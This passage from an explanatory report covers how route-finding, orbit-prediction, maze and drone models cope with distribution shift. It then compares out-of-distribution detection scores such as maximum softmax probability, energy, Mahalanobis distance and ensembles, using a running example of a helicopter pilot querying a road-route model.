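These scores depend on the 1 per cent threshold. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the random-walk model's compression score rises to 0.79 and its recall stays at 0.97, so the figure of 0.50 probably understates the quality of its map. The shortest-path model's recall stayed below 0.3 at every threshold the researchers tried. Its low scores may partly be a reaction to odd histories, because the researchers generated the histories by random walks, which look very different from shortest paths. Anyone studying distribution shift would want to measure that reaction, though.

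Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. They used real streets wherever they could and added an invented street only if a route made no sense without one. The random-walk model's map contained streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they took correct routes and mislabelled turns at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

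### Detours

The next experiment tested whether a bad map matters to someone who only wants directions. The researchers let each model direct a trip, but at every turn there was a fixed chance that they would replace its choice with a random legal one that still left a valid way to the destination. The model then had to continue from the taxi's new position. The table gives the share of trips that were valid.

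| Training data | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The 1 per cent chance of a detour applies at every turn. The average trip in the shortest-path data has about 38 turns, so the chance of at least one detour is 1 − 0.99³⁸, or about 32 per cent. The share of valid trips fell by 30 percentage points. The comparison is rough, since the standard error of the 0.69 is 0.05 and trips vary in length, but it suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a trip invalid. The noisy-path data suggest the same. Those trips average about 52 turns, which gives a 41 per cent chance of a detour, and the share of valid trips fell by 44 points.

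Choosing the detours maliciously made surprisingly little difference to the two weaker models. When the researchers substituted the legal turn that the model had rated least likely, the shortest-path model's share of valid trips at a 1 per cent detour rate was 0.66 instead of 0.69. The random-walk model was affected more at the highest detour rate, where its share of valid trips fell to 0.51.

### Why random walks helped

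The shortest-path data contain one route for each origin and destination. If a taxi leaves that route, the model must continue from a history outside the support of the training distribution, because no shortest path includes a wrong turn. In a random walk, any legal turn can follow any other, so a trip with a detour resembles an ordinary training example.

This also explains why the noisy paths didn't help. They vary more than the shortest paths, but each is still a sensible route to its destination given the traffic, so they give the model no examples of recovering from a turn that made no sense.

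The comparison is imperfect because the random-walk model also had the most data, and it had 1.5 billion parameters against 89 million for the shortest-path model. But the noisy-path model coped worst with detours, even though it was as large as the random-walk model and had about 14 times as much data as the shortest-path model. Model size and the amount of data alone therefore can't explain the result. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. With a 10 per cent chance of a forced move at each turn, a model trained on championship games produced a valid game 5 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for one trained on synthetic games.

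The random-walk model is trained on trips that wander, so it learns to reach the destination but not to get there quickly. A taxi company would want both short routes and the ability to recover from a wrong turn. A model learns mainly one of these from each data set, so the random-walk model isn't simply the better product.

### Unfamiliar places

The models also did worse when only the mix of requests changed, without any detours. To draw their maps, Vafa and colleagues picked origins and destinations at random rather than in the training data's mix. The share of valid routes fell from more than 95 per cent to about 75 per cent for the shortest-path model, 65 for the noisy-path model and 80 for the random-walk model. The streets and the correct routes stayed the same, so this is a pure covariate shift. Training on random walks protected the model much less here than it did against detours.

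In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on sentences about an invented city with 1,024 named places on a grid of 100 by 100 kilometres. Some sentences gave the distance and direction between two places, and others described the shortest route from one to another. The researchers left 200 places out of the route sentences, then tested the model on routes between them.

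If the training data included routes that linked these places to the rest of the city, the model found the exact shortest route 84 per cent of the time, although it had never processed a route between any two of the 200. If the data included no routes to or from them, it found the exact route 0 per cent of the time. It still headed roughly the right way because of the sentences about distance and direction, but on average its routes began about 5 km from the correct starting point and ended about 10 km from the destination. Yet 95 per cent of its individual road choices were legal, so someone who checked the routes one step at a time would have seen little wrong with them. Xia and colleagues also report that the model recovered poorly when they pushed it off its route, and that how well it recovered depended on the distribution of the training data.

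### How a detour differs from a change of vehicle

A detour makes the taxi's route so far unusual, but the taxi still travels by road, and the best route from its current intersection to its destination is unchanged. A model with a perfect street map would therefore handle every detour, and in the experiment the true map scored 1.00 at every detour rate.

A road-map model with a perfect street map could pass every test of compression, distinction and detours and still send the helicopter pilot round by the bridge. So the Manhattan results don't measure how badly a road-map model would serve a pilot. But they do undermine one reason for optimism, the idea that a model with excellent routes must have learned something deep about travel that it could apply to other problems. The shortest-path model produced excellent routes but couldn't reliably recover from a wrong turn, even on streets it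 had been trained on.

### Orbits without gravity

A pair of experiments on planets takes up the same issue in a setting where the underlying rule is a single formula. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses. This predicts where a planet will be, but it doesn't explain the motion or apply to other problems. Isaac Newton later gave the force between two bodies as

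F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law, and so does a great deal else.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

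The researchers then briefly trained the model on a new task, outputting the force on each planet. They supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits in our own solar system. A model that already used forces to predict motion should need few examples, but this one's forces were badly wrong. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used software to search for a formula that fit the model's outputs. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law, so the task was feasible.

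It is harder to establish what the model had learned instead, but an Othello experiment by Vafa and colleagues offers a clue. They trained a model on game moves and then taught it to output the board. The board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the real board. The model had kept enough information for its training task and lost the rest. A road-map model could likewise represent two places identically if the difference between them never affects a road route, even if only one has a radio mast.

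Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from the model's design. They attribute it to missing inductive biases, the built-in preferences that make a learning method choose one rule over another when both fit the data. They changed three things.

The original model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones, so the model had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly learned this. The best simple formula for reading a coordinate from its internal values accounted for 86 per cent of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A model that can't measure distance accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on r², so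 they gave their own model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

That created a new problem, because small errors grew as the model fed its own predictions back in, and some of its predicted planets fell into the sun. The researchers added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to work from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, this version predicted orbits better than the version with bins.

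It still didn't use forces. It fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler would have done. The last change was to restrict the model to the two most recent positions. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the mass. Two positions and the force are enough to find the next position, whereas two positions don't give the model much of a curve to continue. With this restriction, a probe could read the force from the model's internal values almost perfectly, accounting for 99.9 per cent of the variation. With 100 past positions the figure was about 90 per cent, and the shape of the ellipse was what the probe could read almost perfectly.

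The reply shows that a transformer can represent the force, so the earlier failure doesn't reveal a limit of transformers in general. But its experiments posed an easier problem. The simulations had a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the model never had to learn how force depends on the masses. Finding a force with a probe is also different from getting the model to use it in a new task, and Liu and colleagues only speculate that the force-based model would do better in situations unlike its training data. They also knew which law they were looking for and chose the restriction to two positions to suit it.

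The model that continued ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately, because a long history makes it less sensitive to noise. If the researchers had chosen the model that was more accurate on familiar orbits, they would have picked the one without the forces. A company that chooses its road-map model by its score on held-back car journeys could unknowingly make the same kind of choice.

### Mazes larger than the training mazes

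The format of the training examples can matter as much as the model's design. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to cross a grid from a start to a goal without stepping into holes. The 1,000 training maps ranged from 3×3 to 6×6 squares, so the goal was never more than five rows or columns away. The test maps went up to 10×10.

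Each model in the table received the map as a list of coordinates and trained on the same 1,000 maps. The models differ in what they learned to write before the answer. Some wrote nothing, some described each step in words, and some listed the updated coordinates after each step. One wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that tracks which squares it has explored. For the last column, the researchers placed the small training mazes inside 10×10 grids, so the test changed the distance to the goal but not the size of the map.

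| Written before the answer | Familiar sizes | Larger maps, goal at least 6 away | 10×10 throughout, goal at least 6 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Description | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Coordinates | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Coordinates and description | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| A* search | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

On maps of familiar sizes, the models' scores are within 11 percentage points of one another. On larger maps with distant goals, they range from 7 to 83 per cent. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that rewriting the map after every move helps a model keep track of its progress. This is plausible because it turns a long route into a series of single steps, each resembling a step in a small maze.

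Training on more routes through the same places also helped, as it had in Manhattan. Including every shortest solution for the same 1,000 maps raised the result for coordinates and description from 0.83 to 0.91 on the larger maps and from 0.55 to 0.85 in the last column.

A model that copes with size and distance can still fail in other ways. Most of the training mazes had fairly direct solutions. On larger maps, the A* model got 48 per cent right when even the shortest route needed three of the four directions, 17 per cent when it needed all four, and 1 per cent when it had at least eight turns. Further training on 1,000 maps that needed all four directions raised the score on that kind of map from 17 to 55 per cent. The larger maps thus differed from the training mazes in several ways, and good results on one kind of shift were a poor guide to results on the others.

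### A drone in unfamiliar rooms

Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, studied an actual aircraft, a small four-rotor drone that flies to a target using a depth camera. They trained four versions in a simulated room with five upright panels as obstacles. The panels never moved for the first version and alternated between five fixed layouts for the second. For the third, they took new positions each time, spread evenly over the room, and for the fourth, their positions were completely random. All four versions had the same amount of practice at reaching targets, which makes this a cleaner test of variety than the Manhattan experiment.

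Each simulated result below comes from 200 flights. The results in the last column come from three flights per version in a real corridor, which had a bend and industrial objects in place of panels.

| Training layouts | Success in its own training layouts | Random layouts | Ten obstacles | Real corridor with a bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed | 99.5% | 75.0% | 54.5% | 0 of 3 |
| Five fixed | 88.5% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 3 of 3 |
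| New each time, evenly spread | 92.5% | 89.5% | 72.0% | 3 of 3 |
| New each time, random | 88.0% | 88.0% | 67.0% | 3 of 3 |

The version trained on a single layout had the best score in its training room but failed every flight in the real corridor. It had succeeded in all three flights in a straight real corridor with five panels, so the move from simulation to reality did not cause the failures.

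Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. With 200 flights, the gap between 72 and 67 per cent could be due to chance, and the researchers evaluated only one training run of each version. The simulated test with ten obstacles also failed to predict the results of the real one. The versions with one and five fixed layouts performed almost equally in that simulated test, but in the corridor one failed every time and the other succeeded every time.

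Varied training worked here partly because the new obstacles were visible to the drone's camera. A policy that had learned to avoid whatever appeared in the depth image could do the same in a new place. Training on more varied car journeys might well help the road-map model after a wrong turn, but the model receives no input about restricted airspace.

### General-purpose models

Models with much broader training can sometimes do well on tasks they were not specifically trained for. Neuhaus and colleagues tested three models from the Qwen3.5 family on their mazes before any maze training. The middle-sized model, 2B, solved 98 per cent of the small maps and 64 per cent of 10×10 grids with the goal at least six squares away. Narrow training on the small mazes, with coordinates as the written steps, reduced its score on the unfamiliar 10×10 grids to 26 per cent, although it still solved 95 per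 cent of the small maps. Training on A* steps instead raised its score on the 10×10 grids from 64 to 76 per cent.

This is evidence against the idea that a neural network can handle only what was in its last training set, but it is patchy. Without maze training, the larger 4B model solved only 18 per cent of the distant cases and the smaller 0.8B model 12 per cent, so the 2B result doesn't reflect a steady improvement with size. Correct answers also don't guarantee that a model represents the problem consistently. In 2024 tests by Vafa and colleagues, GPT-4, which other models have since overtaken, solved all the seating puzzles in a set. It scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often judged the same new statement differently after two descriptions of the same situation.

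A high score from a general-purpose model is weak evidence of how well a fixed, narrow one would perform. Unlike the road-map model, the general model was probably trained on text containing many mazes and explanations of how to search them, so a new maze may be fairly similar to ones in that text. It can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which the road-map model cannot do.

For the pilot, these results matter most for a free-text request. A general-purpose model that has learned from text about helicopters might find the way through W if it receives the airspace limits with the request. Its broad training would not help with a hidden-context request.

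## How unfamiliar inputs are scored

The researchers in the route-finding experiments could count errors because they had the correct routes. A company that answers live requests doesn't have the correct answers, so it can only examine the request and what happens inside the model for signs that the training data covered nothing similar. The usual tool is a detection score, a number that software computes for one input and compares with a threshold.

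### Choosing and testing a threshold

Suppose that a higher score means a more familiar input. The rule, as Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) write it in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, is then

accept x if S(x) ≥ λ, and flag it as OOD otherwise

where S is the score and λ is the threshold. The company can choose λ using only held-back car requests. If it can tolerate false alarms on 5 per cent of them, it sets λ so that 95 per cent of their scores are at or above it. When a new request arrives, the software computes S and passes the request to the road-map model only if S reaches λ. Otherwise it might refuse the request or send it to a person. Most popular scores are post-hoc, which means that an engineer can add them to a finished model without retraining it.

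Testing a detector requires unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95 per cent, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. "Positive" here means "familiar", so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, and a lower rate is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

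For example, suppose 20 car requests have scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five helicopter requests have scores of 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 10.5. A threshold of 2 accepts 19 of the 20 car requests and three of the five helicopter requests, so the FPR@95 is 60 per cent. The car request scores higher in 80 of the 100 possible car-helicopter pairs, so the AUROC is a respectable 0.80, even though the detector accepts most of the helicopter requests at this threshold.

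The chance that a flagged request is for a helicopter depends on what share of requests come from pilots, although neither measure does. If 10 of 10,000 requests come from pilots, the detector would flag four of those and about 500 car requests, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be for a helicopter.

### Scores based on the output

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = max_k p_k

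One way to score unfamiliar inputs is by the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a model assigns to its top output. It is high when one output is far ahead of the rest. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced this score in 2017, and researchers still use it as the baseline for new methods.

The energy score uses the logits f_k directly:

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(f_k)

This quantity, the log-sum-exp, is high when at least one logit is high. Strictly, the energy is its negative, so low energy means a familiar input. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) drops the minus sign so that a higher score means a more familiar input, and the figures below do the same.

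The table applies both scores to a junction with three roads.

| Logits | Maximum probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 4.07 |
| (2, 1.8, 1.7) | 0.391 | 2.94 |
| (8, 7.9, 7.8) | 0.367 | 9.00 |

Both scores rate the first row as more familiar than the second. They disagree about the third row, which has the lowest maximum probability and the highest log-sum-exp. To see why, let M be the largest logit and let r = log Σ exp(f_k − M), which measures how close the other logits come to it. Then

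log-sum-exp = M + r
log(maximum probability) = −r

In the third row, M is 8 and r is 1.00. The close competitors raise the energy score slightly and lower the maximum probability a lot. The energy score depends mainly on the overall level of the logits, while the maximum probability depends only on the gaps between them.

Either the maximum probability or the energy score can be the better guide. If three roads from a junction are equally fast, an ordinary car request will produce small gaps between their logits, and the maximum probability will be low even though the request is familiar. The energy score avoids this mistake. It would also change if an unfamiliar request lowered every logit by ten, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. For logits of 4 and 1, the log-sum-exp would fall from 4.05 to −5.95.

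The usual loss for classifiers depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly require familiar inputs to have high logits. In practice they usually do, and the energy score relies on this. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), the maximum probability suited one image network, the energy score suited another, and the largest logit alone worked best for a third.

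Krumpl and colleagues measured how well the maximum probability distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from difficult ones. On familiar images, it separated the network's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85. It separated familiar images from OOD images with an AUROC of 0.91 when the network had classified the familiar ones correctly, but only 0.68 when it had misclassified them. A company that used this score would therefore tend to flag difficult car requests, which may be useful but is not the same as detecting helicopter requests.

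### Distances from the training data

Other scores are based on features, the list of numbers that a typical network computes from the input just before it computes the logits. Engineers can record the features of the training examples and measure how far a new input's features are from them.

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much the features normally vary. As *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes the method, an engineer computes the mean features μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all the classes. The matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For a new input with features h, the score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

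d(x) = min_c √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

Here a high value means the input is unfamiliar. Suppose there are two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 5, and one class whose mean is (0, 0). The point (3, 0) has a distance of 3, while (0, 10) has a distance of 2. The second point is further from the mean in the ordinary sense, but it is less unusual because the second feature varies more.

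In a route finder that chooses one road segment at a time, each segment would be a class. Many segments appear in only a few journeys, so their means would be unreliable, and the company might prefer a single mean for all car requests. *MM++* (2026) also lists variants the company could use. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a background distribution, and Mahalanobis++ rescales every feature vector to the same length before computing the distance.

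The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about classes or the shape of the data. It is the distance to the k-th closest training example, with a minus sign so that high means familiar:

S(x) = −‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

If the three closest training examples are at distances 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the score for k = 3 is −0.9. A k greater than 1 prevents a single odd example from making a strange input look familiar.

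The estuary shows how the two distances can differ. Suppose the only features are the destination's map coordinates, and half the training journeys end in town A and half in town B. A single mean for all the data then lies midway between the towns, in the middle of the water. The Mahalanobis distance there is 0, compared with about 1 in either town, so by this measure the water is more familiar than the towns. The nearest training example is almost 6 km away, so the nearest-neighbour score would mark the midpoint as unfamiliar.

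When there are many features, nearest-neighbour scores can make OOD inputs look too close to the training data. *CORE* (2026) describes how this happens when a few training examples become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of inputs. Nearest-neighbour scores also take more computing than output scores, because the software has to store the training features and search them for each request.

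### Density models

A density model estimates how common inputs like x were in training. One method, kernel density estimation, places a small bump on every training example and averages the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)

K is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve. A low p̂(x) means that x is unfamiliar. With a bell curve 1 km wide, a training destination 1 km from x contributes 61 per cent as much as one at x, and a destination 3 km away contributes about 1 per cent as much. At the middle of the estuary, 6 km from both towns, the density is practically zero.

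If the bump is too narrow, the model treats an ordinary address between two recorded ones as unfamiliar, and if it is too wide, the model treats locations in the estuary as familiar. A Gaussian mixture model uses a few larger bumps and fits their positions and shapes to the data. Engineers can apply either method to raw inputs or to features.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting parameters and sometimes on different samples of the data. The models should learn much the same thing where training data are plentiful. Where data are sparse, their answers depend more on their starting parameters, so disagreement can be a sign of an unfamiliar input.

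Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied this idea to self-driving cars. In their method, robust imitative planning, each model learns from recordings of expert driving and estimates how likely an expert would be to follow a given plan. Their illustration has three models and three plans, and two of the plans end in disaster.

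| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The planner would choose plan 1 if it used only model 1 and plan 2 if it used only model 2, and both plans would be disastrous. With both models, it chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest, which is plan 3. Averaging the scores would also pick plan 3 here, and Filos and colleagues tested a version that averages the logarithms of the scores.

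Choosing a plan is separate from detecting that the scene is unfamiliar. For detection, they use the variance of the logarithms of the scores:

u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y | x)]

where q_k(y | x) is model k's score for plan y in scene x. In the illustration, the variance is 0.21 for plan 1, 0.32 for plan 2 and 0.11 for plan 3. If the variance of the chosen plan exceeds a threshold, the car can ask a human driver to take over. The researchers set this threshold on validation data to achieve a chosen rate of missed failures, so they needed examples of failures as well as familiar scenes.

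Filos and colleagues trained the models in one simulated town and tested them on road layouts that it didn't contain. At roundabouts, the version that uses the lowest score completed 42 per cent of the trips without breaking a rule, compared with 20 per cent for a single model of the same kind. On hills, the figures were 88 and 70 per cent. They also collected 50 scenes per method that led to a crash and examined the scores from four seconds earlier. The variance across the ensemble was a useful warning, but the likelihood of the plan under a single model was not. A density model can thus fail as a warning even when it gives a probability for the exact action the car is about to take.

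### How the scores compare

Most comparisons use photographs, because pictures of things a classifier has no class for are easy to find. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) averages results over four collections of familiar images, from the small pictures of CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes. It reprints the figures in the table from the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

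| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.844 | 48.7% |
| Energy | 0.854 | 50.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.725 | 63.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.855 | 43.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.862 | 43.2% |

The best method Park and colleagues tested was a new one of their own, which reached an AUROC of 0.879 and an FPR@95 of 40.1 per cent. The differences between methods are modest, except that the plain Mahalanobis distance did poorly. The energy score has a better AUROC than the maximum probability but a worse FPR@95, so the order of two methods can depend on the measure.

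How well a detector works also depends on how engineers trained the network. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same architecture and familiar images but different training methods. SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal values before computing an energy score, had the best average rank. GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers, came second. SCALE's average rank was only 5.15 out of 21, so it was far from always the best. Detection improved with network accuracy up to the level of the standard network, then declined slightly.

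When a method had settings to tune, Krumpl and colleagues used validation data that included OOD images. This is common practice, but the company may have no examples of the unfamiliar requests it will receive. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) shows that fitting a detector to images from the same OOD collection later used to test it can inflate the result, even if the test images themselves are new. A fairer test keeps the whole collection out of the fitting.

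In September 2026, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues introduced a harder benchmark in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They searched ImageNet-1k's own test images for labelling mistakes and found 655 pictures of things that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray". Because these pictures come from the same source as the familiar ones, a detector can't identify them by a difference in photographic style.

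The lowest FPR@95 among combinations of 21 detectors and eight networks trained on ImageNet-1k was 64.4 per cent, so even the best combination accepted almost two-thirds of the unfamiliar pictures. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance were best for six of the eight networks, usually by a small margin. For one of the strongest networks, the best FPR@95 was 65.0 per cent on the new pictures, but on 14 older OOD collections it ranged from 1.2 per cent, for plant photographs, to 48.2 per cent. A detector may therefore catch 99 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs in one collection and still miss many that resemble the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a similar average, 66.5 per cent, for the maximum probability, and its title states the basic objection to such scores.

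The ranking can reverse on data other than everyday photographs. In *MARVEL* (2026), which covers three collections of medical images, the maximum probability was the best score, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.92. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores were roughly 0.15 to 0.20 lower. These results come from networks trained with the paper's own method, which may favour output scores. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, every detector that did not learn from OOD examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance across 264 settings. The highest average AUROC among them was 0.531. Models that predict material properties estimate numbers, as do models that predict travel times, so a detector's success with photograph classifiers may not carry over to routing.

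### A test on moving vehicles

In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) tested detectors on models that predict where vehicles will go next. These tests are closer to routing than tests on photographs are, though each prediction covers only about five seconds. Their main data set, Shifts, contains recordings from six cities. The training data excludes two of them, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, as well as rain, sleet and snow.

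Their own score uses a vehicle's recent path, which is already recorded. An extra network predicts the second half of the path from the first half, and the software compares the prediction with what happened. It then computes the gradient of the error with respect to the values entering the network's last layer. The size of this gradient indicates how much those values would have to change to fit the path. A large gradient should mean the scene is unfamiliar.

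This score had an AUROC of 0.710 on Shifts. A Gaussian mixture model fitted to the features had 0.568, and detectors based on robust imitative planning had between 0.509 and 0.528, hardly better than chance. Using five models instead of one didn't help. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because Filos and colleagues tested whether disagreement comes before a crash, while Shifts tests whether a scene comes from a new city or new weather, and a car may drive well in a new city. Still, the Shifts results are a good reason not to assume that an ensemble will detect every change of surroundings.

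De Vita and colleagues then removed all right turns, all left turns or all fast trajectories from the training data of a second collection, Argoverse, and used the removed trajectories as OOD inputs. Their score reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for kernel density estimation. But on Argoverse the unfamiliar trajectories often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what happened on Shifts. The researchers suspect that training went badly after they had removed so much data. An engineer who has only familiar data can't tell whether larger or smaller gradients indicate an unfamiliar trajectory, and choosing the wrong direction would make the detector flag the wrong vehicles.

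### What each helicopter request offers a detector

Every score gives a hidden-context request from a pilot the same value as the identical request from a driver. If pilots ask for the same pairs of places as drivers, in the same proportions, every score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and an FPR@95 of 95 per cent. A distance score may well flag a pilot's request for a route to an oil platform, but it would do so because of the destination, and would do the same for a driver who typed the wrong coordinates.

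For a constant-field request, a detector can easily spot an unfamiliar vehicle by reading the form itself and checking whether the value in the vehicle field occurred in training. This one-line check has an AUROC of 1 for helicopter requests and never flags a car. It would also flag "van", for which the road route may be fine.

A detector that uses the network's outputs or features instead may miss the same request. In the earlier example with small random weights, the change to "helicopter" lowers the maximum probability at one junction only from 0.953 to 0.937, and the log-sum-exp from 4.05 to 3.87. Scores for ordinary car requests probably vary much more than that, so a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of them would probably accept the helicopter request too. If weight decay has shrunk the weight on the vehicle field almost to zero, the features hardly change either, so distance scores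 based on them also fail. An ensemble fails too, because all its models have learned to ignore the field. Without weight decay, the models would keep different random weights and might disagree a little.

Distance scores computed from the raw form depend on the units. If places are in kilometres and the vehicle is 0 or 1, a helicopter request from A to B is only one unit from the matching car request, so the nearest-neighbour score treats it like a journey that starts 1 km away. The vehicle field never varies in the training data, so its variance is zero, the matrix Σ has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance can't be computed directly. A common remedy is to add a small number to each variance. If that number is 0.000001, the helicopter request has a distance of at least 1,000, and the detector will flag it.

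In a free-text request, the detector has to pick out the word "helicopter" as the sign that the input is unfamiliar. If the word never appeared in training, a check against the known vocabulary will flag it, though it will also flag misspelt street names. A company that uses a language model with broader training can compare the model's features for the pilot's sentence with those for past car requests. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a test of this kind on CLINC150, a collection of user requests, some of them for things not covered by the training requests. The pilot's request is hard to detect this way because "Find me a helicopter route from A to B" shares nearly all its words with a car request, and a change of town might move the features further than the change of vehicle does.

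The company could help the detector by listing other vehicles. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a method of this kind on models that compare images with words. It computes how similar the input is to the names of known classes and to a list of names outside them, and the score is the known names' share of the total:

S(x) = Σ_known a / (Σ_known a + Σ_other a), where a = exp(similarity / 0.01)

The same formula could be used to compare a sentence with phrases. If the pilot's request has a similarity of 0.80 to "car route" and 0.85 to "helicopter route", the score is 0.007. If the similarities are swapped, the score is 0.993.

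The list has to contain the right names. Without a list, the best FPR@95 for each of eight models averaged 77.8 per cent on the Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures. Listing a language model's suggestions for close relatives of each class reduced the average to 58.6 per cent, and listing the correct names reduced it to 13.8 per cent. The last figure isn't achievable in practice because it requires knowing the answers in advance, but a routing company could easily think to list helicopters. The company would also have to run the detector on the pilot's original sentence, before any language component reduces it to A and B.

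## What those scores cannot detect

A detection score is a function of the input, so it can't detect a hidden-context request. If a driver and a pilot enter identical requests for the same journey, any such score will be the same for both.

1. Both requests contain only A and B, so x = x′.
2. Therefore S(x) = S(x′), and any threshold either accepts both requests or flags both.

The proof assumes nothing about how S works, so it also covers scores nobody has invented yet. Adding randomness doesn't help either, because a detector that flags the request from A to B with probability q flags drivers and pilots at the same rate. If one in ten of these requests comes from a pilot, about nine out of ten flags will be for drivers, whatever q is. The company can make the detector distinguish pilots from drivers only by changing what it receives as input.

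Constant-field and free-text requests contain the word "helicopter", so the proof doesn't apply to them. A detector can still miss them, depending on the score and the model's training.

### Unusual features and uncertain answers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual scores measure the wrong thing. The company wants to know whether a request comes from a different distribution. A distance score measures whether the request's features are unusual, and an output score measures whether the model is uncertain which of its known answers to give. Either score can flag a familiar request or miss an unfamiliar one. The extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tests this mainly on photographs.

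In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its task had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A smaller network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

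To estimate how much of the error a better score could remove, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and OOD images. A real detector has no OOD examples, so they treated the oracle's remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, as irreducible. For the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, this error was still more than 5 per cent on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult image collection. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, since a classifier with a curved boundary might separate the same features better. But the best practical score consistently performed worse than the oracle.

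Much of that gap comes from features that don't help distinguish OOD images from in-distribution ones. When the researchers used OOD images to choose which feature directions to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other collections, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what kind of OOD images to expect.

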